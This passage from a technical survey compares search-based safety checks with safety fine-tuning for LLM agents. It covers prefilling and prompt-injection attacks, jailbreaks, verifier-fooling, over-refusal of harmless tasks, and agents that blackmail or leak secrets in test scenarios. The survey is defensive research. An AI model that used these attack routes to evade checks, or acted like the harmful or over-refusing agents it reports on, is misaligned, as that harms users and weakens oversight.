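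Strong models have this problem too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the models tested. With tools, its rate rose to 18.1%. Developers who want safe agents therefore probably need to train them on tool use as well as conversation.

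### Training an agent to check before acting

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MOSAIC. At each step, the agent writes a plan and may then write a safety check, which covers factors such as possible harm and whether the action is reversible. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task with an explanation. Through training, the agent learns when a check is worth writing.

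During training, the model attempts each task four times. A language model judge compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and each attempt earns reward for its wins. Smaller terms in the reward favour correct formatting and penalise long output. This closely resembles best-of-four sampling, except that the comparisons are used to change the model's weights instead of to choose an output. Because the judge reads whole attempts, it can prefer an attempt in which the agent refused a hostile instruction at once to one in which it followed the instruction for several steps before stopping.

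The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, and the tests came from other benchmarks. Each table cell gives the results before and after training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
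| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Attacks in tool outputs that succeed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Agarwal and colleagues say that the training corrects each model's main fault. That fairly describes Phi-4, which had refused far too many harmless tasks. But Phi-4 also became less safe on all four measures of harm and attack in the table, though its leaks of private information fell from 38% to 32% in a separate test.

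The safety checks can't explain all of these changes. After training, Qwen3 wrote a check on only 0.1% of its turns, and its output on harmless tasks fell from 1,172 tokens per turn to 262. Its large gain in completed tasks probably came from avoiding endless reasoning. The checks seem to matter more for Qwen2.5, which wrote them on 72% of turns. A version of Qwen2.5 without the checks refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the version with them.

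GPT-4o improved a great deal without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave it the same prompts and refusal tool, its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92%, and its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. It also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks. The small models appear to have had the prompts and tool before training too, since they already wrote some checks, so the table mostly shows what training added. For a capable model, a developer should try the prompts and tool alone before training the model.

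### Rewarding safe queries as well as safe answers

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that answer questions using a search engine gave harmful answers more often than the same models without retrieval. For example, an agent might look up kidnapping cases to warn the user about the law, then repeat operational details from the documents. Training the agents only to answer correctly made the problem worse.

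SafeSearch trains the agent on a mix of about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 harmful requests. For ordinary questions, the agent earns reward for correct answers. For harmful requests, it loses 1.5 points for an unsafe answer and earns 1 to 4 points for a safe one, depending on how helpful the answer is. It also earns a smaller reward for each safe search query and receives a smaller penalty for each unsafe one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table shows the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests and the share of correct answers on a set of trivia questions.

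| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Trivia correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Untrained agent | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Same agent, unsafe queries blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

Blocking unsafe queries hardly helped, but this is a weak comparison of filtering with training because the filter didn't check the final answer. The trained agent became safer partly by searching less. On RRB, it queried the search engine for 22% of harmful requests, down from 73%. Without the reward for safe queries, harmful answers on RRB rose from 2.2% to 8.9%. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 49% of the WildTeaming prompts, which use jailbreaks.

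Zhan and colleagues used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge safety during training and in the final tests. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated SafeSearch with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found harmful answers in 18.7%, 17.9% and 23.4% of cases on the same three sets. That is still a large improvement over the untrained agent, but much smaller than originally reported.

GPT-4o-mini seems to be a somewhat stricter judge, since it also rated the untrained agent as more harmful, but that accounts for only part of the gap. Differences in how the two teams trained and ran the agent may explain some of the rest. SafeSearch may also have learned to score well with its particular judge, which would be another case of over-optimisation, this time through changes to the model's weights.

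### Safety in the first few tokens

Training that mainly changes how responses begin can make a model look safer than it is. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version differed from the untrained one mostly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

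Ordinary training does little to make a model safe beyond the opening of its answer. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 gave a harmful answer in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

The paper's fix was to train the model on 256 harmful requests. Many of the training examples began with a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This cut the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5% and slightly reduced general helpfulness. Repeated sampling with different temperatures and related settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of requests before this training and 11.3% after it. Search depends on varied candidates, so raising the temperature to get more variety could also make a model with shallow safety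 training propose harmful candidates more often.

This training works less well when the harmful opening is longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after being given 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppresses harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. This should help, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which reviews this evidence, still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

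Zhang and colleagues' own solution monitors the model at test time without changing its weights. At regular intervals, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and a simple classifier checks the model's internal activations at that point. If they indicate harm, the system stops the response. This caught nearly all harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens. Evidently, harmful and harmless text still produced different activations, and the test-time check made better use of this difference than the extra training did.

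### Safety lost in later training

Further fine-tuning can quickly remove safety training. Qi and colleagues trained the safe version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. Training on harmless data also raised the rate, to 23.4% with dialogue summaries and 15.4% with database queries. Gemma hardly changed with the same harmless data, so the effect depends on the model.

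The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens. With this constraint, training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as without it.

Agents are especially exposed to this because developers often fine-tune them to complete tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of web browsing or programming. The table shows results before and after this training.

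| Model and task type | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Agents complete more harmful tasks after training partly because they are more capable, since an agent that can barely use a website can't do much harm on it. Qwen2.5-7B carried out far more harmful web tasks after training even though it refused slightly more of them. The drops in refusal for Llama and Gemini are better evidence that training weakened their safety. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Training made such openings less likely and made openings that start the task more likely.

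Forcing Llama's responses to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Hahm and colleagues had more success searching for better prefixes. One model proposed them, and the system kept those that preserved both refusals and performance on ordinary tasks.

Removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use trajectories, then tested it in scenarios that give an agent an incentive to leak secrets or blackmail someone. Even when the trajectories were harmless, the rate of such behaviour rose to 15.5%. The problem appeared only in particular settings, so routine testing could easily miss it.

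Fine-tuning the agent doesn't change a verifier that runs as a separate model. If the agent also acts as its own verifier, the same training could weaken both its behavior and its verification.

### Putting search into the weights

A developer can also use search to produce training data. In best-of-N distillation, the system samples many outputs for each training prompt, and the model learns to produce the best ones directly. Sessa and colleagues add reinforcement learning that rewards each new output according to its rank among the original model's outputs. Imitation encourages the model to cover the full range of good outputs, while the ranking reward concentrates it on the best ones.

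They also repeat the process with small values of $N$. Best-of-two applied to a model that already behaves like best-of-two is equivalent to best-of-four, so ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024 while drawing only two candidates at a time. Training is imperfect in practice, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that its distilled model came closer to best-of-N than other training methods did, but that best-of-N itself was still the most effective. These studies mainly measured text quality and general performance, so they don't show how well distillation preserves safety.

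COMPASS instead uses tree search to teach safety to agents that query a search engine. It looks for trajectories that end in harm, which is the reverse of what search does in a deployed system:

1. Starting from a harmful request, the model explores different queries, readings of the evidence and answers. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimates which branches are most likely to lead to a harmful answer while looking innocent.
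2. When a branch succeeds, the system finds the earliest risky step, along with later risky steps and the final answer.
3. The model explains the danger at each of these points and writes a safer alternative.
4. The developers fine-tune the agent to prefer the safer step, using DPO, and mix in ordinary questions to preserve its usefulness.

This exploration does no damage, because the agent only queries a local collection of documents. Training on the earliest risky step also identifies where the agent went wrong, which a single reward at the end doesn't. The table gives averages over the three sets of harmful requests and over three sets of ordinary questions. GPT-4o-mini judged safety.

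| System | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 52.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| Unsafe queries blocked | 43.5% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 29.2% |
| SafeSearch | 20.0% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 34.1% |

COMPASS was only slightly safer than SafeSearch on Qwen, but it used about 10,000 training examples, compared with SafeSearch's 91,000. On Llama it was clearly safer, even though the trajectories came from Qwen. Training isn't always safer than filtering, since a filter that blocked unsafe queries on Llama left fewer harmful answers than SafeSearch did. Both models are small, and after COMPASS they still gave harmful answers to 23% and 30% of the WildTeaming prompts.

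After a model is fine-tuned on the results of a search, it needs only one sample per request and no verifier, so it can apply what it learned where drawing several candidates is impractical. But the system no longer checks each output before using it, so if the model has learned the wrong behaviour for some kind of request, nothing stops the unsafe reply. Fine-tuning also trains any verifier mistakes into the weights, so replacing the verifier doesn't remove them.

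A developer can restore the check by running search on the trained model, but should be careful about reusing the same reward model. If a model already behaves like best-of-16, drawing 16 candidates from it and choosing with the same scores is equivalent to best-of-256 on the original model. That could push the system past the point where over-optimisation begins, even though 16 candidates would have been safe with the original model. A different verifier would be better for the second stage, especially one that makes different mistakes.

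## How much compute and time does search cost compared with fine-tuning?

Search uses extra compute for every decision, while fine-tuning uses a large amount once, at the start. A system that makes enough decisions will therefore use less compute overall with fine-tuning, provided that training makes it safe enough. A search that uses a lot of compute can still finish quickly if its parts run in parallel.

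### When does training pay for itself?

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one candidate and $v$ the cost of checking it. An agent without search pays $g$ per decision and best-of-N pays $N(g+v)$, so search adds

$$(N-1)g + Nv.$$

Fine-tuning costs $F$ once, and the trained agent still pays $g$ per decision. Training becomes the cheaper option after

$$\frac{F}{(N-1)g + Nv}$$

decisions. With eight candidates and $v = 0.1g$, search adds $7g + 0.8g = 7.8g$ per decision, so the break-even point is $F/7.8g$. If training costs as much as generating a million actions, that is about 128,000 decisions, or 6,400 tasks of 20 steps each. A popular agent could get there in a day, while a small company's internal tool might take years.

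$F$ is hard to estimate. Qi and colleagues trained on only 256 harmful requests, while SafeSearch used about 91,000 prompts and a judge model. Training can also include its own search, as MOSAIC's did. After training, the developer has to test whether the new model has lost other abilities, and may have to repeat the work for the next base model.

Rejection sampling uses much less compute than best-of-N when most candidates pass. In the earlier example where the verifier passed 88.3% of candidates, the system needs 1.13 draws on average, which adds only about $0.25g$ per decision. It therefore takes about 32 times as many decisions as with best-of-N for the added compute to equal the compute used for training. But rejection sampling uses more compute when most candidates are unsafe. If the verifier passes only 9% of candidates, a system capped at four draws makes about 3.5 draws per decision.

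The assumption that $v = 0.1g$ is rough. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured time rather than compute. Its agent, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's own verifier, which wrote a reason for each decision, took 1.57 seconds, or 42% as long. Llama Guard 3 8B, which gave only a verdict, took 0.15 seconds, or 4% as long. If compute followed the same ratios, best-of-eight would add $10.4g$ with the slower verifier and $7.3g$ with the faster one, so most of the added compute would still come from generating candidates. The choice of verifier would matter more for rejection sampling, which would add $0.61g$ with the slower verifier and $0.18g$ with the faster one.

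A fine-tuned agent can also keep a verifier. If it draws one candidate and checks it once, it still saves $7.7g$ per decision compared with best-of-eight. Dropping the check would save little more.

### Building and updating the verifier

Search has a fixed cost too, because someone has to build the verifier. If that costs $W$, the break-even point falls to

$$\frac{F-W}{(N-1)g+Nv},$$

and if $W$ is larger than $F$, training is cheaper from the start.

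Some verifiers are just a prompt, but others need a lot of training data. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on 4 million automatic safety scores. That verifier works only with language models that divide text into the same tokens, so switching the agent to another model family can require training a new one. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label data from 5,288 agent trajectories, then trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier on the labeled data.

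Verifiers also need upkeep. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It compares requests and replies with lists of what each agent should and shouldn't handle. Uber drafts the list of permitted requests by having a language model read the agent's code, then runs the verifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, to find legitimate requests that the list omits. The lists can go out of date when the agent's prompts, tools or data sources change.

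### Why more computation doesn't always mean more waiting

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens, which measure computation, from sequential tokens, which set the minimum delay. If a system draws eight candidates that average 300 tokens, and the longest has 420, it uses 2,400 total tokens but only 420 sequential tokens. With enough hardware available to generate the candidates in parallel, the user waits only for the longest candidate and the check.

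On a busy server the wait can be much longer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) give three reasons in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. Some candidates may have to queue until others finish. A larger batch is also more likely to include an unusually long response. Finally, every extra sequence can slow down the rest, although this slowdown is tiny if the server is already handling many sequences.

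An agent also has to wait for its tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for a task as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + \sum_i t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)},$$

where the sums run over the agent's steps. An extra two seconds of checking is a large delay if the tool responds at once, but hardly noticeable if each call takes a minute.

Ma and colleagues tested models of different sizes on text games with fixed time limits. When the game responded immediately, a model with 8 billion parameters sometimes beat one with 32 billion, because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games. These tests didn't involve search, but they suggest that taking longer to choose a better action is easier to justify when tools are slow.

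Some methods have unavoidable delays because each stage needs the result of the previous one. InferenceGuard took 71 seconds per response, for example, and SafePred roughly tripled its agent's latency.

A short sequence of refinements can be faster than a large parallel batch of samples. *CoRefine* (2026) reports that an average of 2.7 rounds of refinement took 63% less time than voting over 20 samples. But the gain varies a lot. For one model on a mathematics competition, the basic version of CoRefine took only 12% less time, while a version with a tree search took 61% less. The paper gives these times in hours for a whole benchmark, so they may be a poor guide to how long one user waits.

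### Delays measured in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measured how long safety checks take. One of these checks, Uber's verifier, is in production, and the others were run in benchmarks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested checks for simulated robots, including RoboSafe, which reasons about every low-level action before the robot carries it out.

| Source | What the system checks | Added delay |
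|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | User's request and final reply | 19–25 milliseconds per model call (median) |
| *StepGuard* | Every tool call | 0.60 seconds per call |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Every step | 1.57 seconds per step |
| Sun and colleagues | Every plan, with repeated feedback | 5.1 seconds per step |
| *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (RoboSafe) | Every low-level robot action | 22.81 seconds per episode |

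The hardware and tasks differ across the table, so it isn't a ranking. The robot study gives a fairer comparison of designs. Fixed rules took almost no time, and a single call to a fine-tuned verifier took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode. Systems that used a general language model or several models took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

Uber's figure excludes network and application overhead. Ninety percent of the model calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. This verifier is fast partly because it doesn't inspect the agent's intermediate actions, so if the disk-space agent deleted "old_runs" halfway through a task, a check on the final reply would come too late to prevent the deletion.

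Checking every action doesn't have to slow an agent down much. In *StepGuard*, agents made about 4.2 tool calls per task, and the checks took 2.5 seconds in total, or 7% of the time spent on the task.

Repeated feedback slows agents down but can make them resist more attacks and complete more legitimate tasks. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it increased the average step time from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the largest added delay was 24 seconds. The average attack success rate fell from 74% to 10%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28% to 69%.

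Feedback can also offset some of the compute and time it adds by keeping the agent from wasting steps on an attacker's instructions. In Mou and colleagues' tests, feedback less than doubled the number of input tokens, and agents finished in fewer steps. None of these systems compares several parallel candidates, so these delays come from checks and feedback, not from best-of-N.

### Why tree search cost more than best-of-N

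Qiu and colleagues found tree search less efficient than best-of-N when they compared the two on safety, even though tree search can abandon a harmful response before the model finishes writing it.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B with a prefilling attack, which forces the model's answer to begin with the opening of a harmful response. The defence then had to steer the rest of the answer, up to 32 tokens, towards safety, using Llama Guard 3 1B to score the text. At about 90 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations) of compute, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

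Tree search used more compute than best-of-N because it called the verifier more often. Best-of-N scores each complete response once. Tree search uses a process reward model, which scores unfinished text, and calls it for every continuation it considers. Comparing four possible next tokens at each of 32 positions takes 128 calls for a single draft. The verifier had one-eighth as many parameters as the language model, but these calls still used much of the compute budget.

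When beam search considered four continuations instead of two, compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP and attack success fell from 78% to 56%. The published rates are consistent with a test of 32 prompts, in which case the drop in attack success would be seven prompts.

Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of reward model calls with a "multifurcation" reward model. An ordinary process reward model takes a draft plus one possible next token and returns a single score. The multifurcation model takes only the draft and returns a score for every possible next token, so the search needs one call per draft, however many tokens it considers.

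To train this model, the researchers had Llama Guard score every partial response in a set of existing conversations. At each position, the new model learned to predict the score for the token that came next. Training did not correct its predictions for tokens that never appeared in the data, so the search excludes those tokens. The search also stores the computation for shared openings and reuses it across drafts.

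The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful requests. Every defence had about the same compute budget as best-of-32.

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-N | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

SAFFRON-1 needed around 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success on HEx-PHI to about 0.4, while the best alternative needed around 190. A rate of 0.4 is still high, and keeping 64 drafts at a time only lowered it to 0.336.

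The test covered one type of attack on one 8-billion-parameter model. Because of the 32-token limit, it couldn't show whether a response that starts to refuse would turn harmful later. The savings may not apply to agents, because a verifier often can't judge a command until it is complete.

For this attack, fine-tuning seems to take less compute and time than search. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to recover from harmful openings, which cut the attack's success rate to below 5% without any search. The models and test conditions differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues ran a model with this kind of training, but they compared only the style of its answers and found its refusals repetitive.

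### More samples at every step

Agents multiply the compute and time that search takes, because they make many decisions per task. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, measured this with gpt-oss-120b on two benchmarks of web tasks. At each step, the model proposed one or more actions, a language model grouped those that meant the same thing, and the system executed the most common action. The last row shows their method, CATTS, at its best setting for each benchmark.

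| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite: success | WebArena-Lite: tokens | Online-Mind2Web: success | Online-Mind2Web: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| 5, with CATTS | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, sampling ten candidate actions per step raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points but used nearly ten times as many tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, sampling more candidates made the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes were split between similar actions with different wording, which would hurt performance more on Online-Mind2Web's longer tasks.

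Token counts may overstate how much compute search uses, because most of the tokens are in the prompt. When candidates share a prompt, a server can process it once, store the result, and reuse it for all the candidates at that step.

CATTS uses the vote to decide whether a step needs another model call. It calculates the gap between the vote shares of the two most popular actions. If the gap is large, the system executes the winner. Otherwise, it prompts the same model again to act as an arbiter and pick the best candidate. A variant uses entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread, instead of the gap.

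Suppose the disk-space agent draws five candidates and the system calls the arbiter when the gap is below 0.5. If four candidates list the folder and one deletes it, the gap is 0.6 and the system lists the folder. If two list it, two delete it and one asks the user, the gap is zero and the system calls the arbiter to choose.

Skipping the arbiter when the vote is clear may also prevent mistakes. Lee and colleagues initially used the arbiter at every step. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority, and on 46.9% of the others. This doesn't prove that overruling the majority caused the failures, since the arbiter may do so more often on hard tasks.

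CATTS called the arbiter on about 40 to 60% of steps, but it still drew five candidates at every step, so it used more than four times as many tokens as an agent without search. The 47.9% result is for the best threshold on WebArena-Lite, and the average over all tested settings was 45.6%.

These figures measure task success, but the rule could work badly for safety because a unanimous vote to delete "old_runs" would never reach the arbiter.

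### Spending more on actions that could do more damage

A safety check should also depend on what happens if the action is wrong. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a rule that estimates the probability $p$ that an action is wrong and the severity $c$ of the consequences, from 0 to 1. The system then picks the check $m$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\gamma_m\,p\,c + \lambda k_m + \mu q_m.$$

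Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of failures that remain after the check, $k_m$ is the compute the check uses, and $q_m$ is the burden of interrupting the user. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ put compute and user burden on the same scale as harm.

In the simulations, verification uses 1 unit of compute and leaves 42% of failures. A sandbox trial uses 1.6 units and leaves 15%, and human approval uses 2.2 units and leaves 4%. A sandbox is available only for reversible changes, and human approval only for serious irreversible ones.

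The table applies the rule to three actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. It uses $\lambda = 0.02$ and made-up severities, and leaves out the downside of interruptions.

| Action | Severity | Run directly | Verify | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the folder | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | Not available |
| Move the folder to the bin | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.044 (sandbox) |
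| Delete it permanently | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | 0.051 (approval) |

The system lists the folder without a check, tries the move in a sandbox, and asks a person before the deletion. A rule based only on uncertainty would handle all three actions the same way.

Zhang and colleagues simulated tasks of 20 actions each and counted those with at least one seriously harmful failure. Without checks, 32.8% of tasks had one. Choosing which actions to check by uncertainty alone reduced this to 14.75%, and CASEL reduced it to 7.02% with the same compute. A simpler rule that ranked actions by $p \times c$ reduced it slightly further, to 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to a person for approval.

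Most of CASEL's benefit came from matching the check to whether the action was reversible. When the system could only verify actions, 15.5% of tasks were harmful. Adding a ledger that limited total risk over the task also made results worse at equal compute, with 11.8% of tasks harmful, because the system spent effort on low-risk actions late in the task once the agent had reached the limit. Ledgers such as the one in *G-CARB* may still be useful, but this result shows that they can direct checks to the wrong actions.

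The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, and the figure for human approval looks optimistic. It assumes that people stop 96% of failures, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, the harmful share under CASEL rose from 7% to 21%, only slightly below the 24.3% under the uncertainty rule.

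### Stopping before the budget runs out

A system can also save computation by drawing candidates only while they are likely to help. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each draw as a purchase and stops when the expected improvement is worth less than the price. Suppose the best candidate so far outscores a share $u$ of the model's outputs. By a formula in Jacobson and colleagues' paper, one more draw will raise that share by an average of

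$$\frac{(1-u)^2}{2}.$$

If the best candidate so far beats half of all outputs, drawing one more sample raises that share by 12.5 percentage points on average. If it already beats 90%, the average gain is 0.5 points. The system also needs a fixed safety standard, because a candidate that beats 90% of outputs can still be harmful if nearly all outputs are harmful.

Checking after each draw whether to stop saves computation but takes longer. In theory, a system that draws one candidate at a time can match best-of-40 with about 20 draws on average, but the draws have to run one after another. As a compromise, Jacobson and colleagues draw at most two batches. After the first, their algorithm decides whether to draw the second based on the best score so far and how long the first batch took. If the server was slow, it accepts a lower score.

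Jacobson and colleagues tested this in simulations with stored scores from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, measuring a weighted total of computation and waiting time. When waiting was weighted heavily, the method reduced the total needed to match best-of-40 by 28% if a batch's delay was proportional to its size. The reduction was 2.6% if half of the delay depended on batch size, and zero if none did. They expect most servers to fall between the extremes, so the practical savings may be small.

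Another option is to share a sampling budget among many requests. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) draw a few responses to each prompt, then use the rest of the budget on the prompts where more draws seem most useful. On prompts that included a safety dataset, their method was competitive with splitting a 20% larger budget equally. But as Jacobson and colleagues point out, it saves no compute or time on a single live request, because it still uses the whole budget and takes two rounds to do so.

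For long responses, the system can abandon poor candidates before they are finished. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) start with a very large batch and score the unfinished responses whenever the processor is about to run out of memory. They drop the lowest scorers and continue the rest. On one processor, this method reached the same scores as best-of-N on 16 to 32 processors, in a similar amount of time.

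The method relies on early scores predicting final ones, which they often did in these tests. It could fail on a response that starts out harmless and becomes harmful later, and it saves little compute on short tool calls. It also makes searches over thousands of candidates practical, which raises the risk of over-optimisation.

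## Which approach holds up better against attacks and unfamiliar situations?

Combining safety training with an outside verifier usually works better than either alone, because an attacker has to make the model propose something harmful and also get it past the verifier. This advantage holds only if the attacker can't change the system, since someone who downloads the weights can remove both the safety training and the verifier.

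The table compares the approaches in five situations.

| Situation | Search | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Helps if the model still proposes some safe replies and the verifier can recognise the harmful ones | Makes harmful replies rarer, but new wordings can get through | Usually best |
| Prompt injection | Can block an action that the user never asked for | Has made some recent models much harder to attack | Lowest measured attack rates |
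| Attack aimed at the verifier | Weak, because selection can favour the output that fools the verifier | Unaffected, since there is no verifier | The model's own refusals still offer some protection |
| Attacker has the weights | No protection, because the attacker can leave out the search | Little protection, because further training can remove it | No better than fine-tuning |
| Unfamiliar task, no attacker | Depends on whether the verifier can get the relevant facts | Depends on whether trained habits carry over | Helps if the model and the verifier make different mistakes |

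### Training and outside checks against the same attacks

An ideal test would take three copies of a base model, give one safety training, one search and one both, then have the same attacker target all three. No published study seems to have done this for agents. The closest evidence is in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), where Anthropic tested older and newer models against prompt injections, with and without outside checks.

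The coding and computer-use tests used probes as checks. These inspect each tool's output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser tests instead used auto mode, which combines probes with the verifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with checks | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with checks |
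|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (probes) | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use (probes) | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser (auto mode) | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

In coding and computer use, the newer model alone resisted attacks better than the older model with probes. In the browser, the older model with auto mode did far better than the newer model alone. Auto mode may be the stronger check because it also examines the action, so an injection that the probes miss still has to produce an action that the verifier allows.

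The benefits of a better model and of the check also seem to multiply. In coding, probes cut successful attacks to about a third on both models, so Opus 5 kept its advantage over Opus 4.8. We would expect roughly this if a better model makes fewer unsafe proposals and the check then removes a similar share of the rest.

Neither check chooses among several candidates, so these results don't measure full search. Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.8 in more than its safety training. The zero for auto mode may not hold against someone deliberately trying to fool it. Anthropic explains in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) that the attacks in its browser test came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

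The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) compared the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an unaligned model. The safety-trained model had lower attack success rates with every test-time defence tested, but those defences changed the prompt or the token probabilities rather than selecting among samples. Training did better than the search method SAFFRON-1 against attacks that force a harmful opening to the response, but those results come from separate experiments with different models.

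Training can also target prompt injection directly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model built to find successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Instructions hidden in tool output succeeded 3.77% of the time. The second figure matters more for an agent, and at that rate a verifier would still have plenty of attacks to catch. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than Sol.

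Strong models still comply with some openly harmful requests. Without additional safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks in Anthropic's tests.

### Attackers can try again

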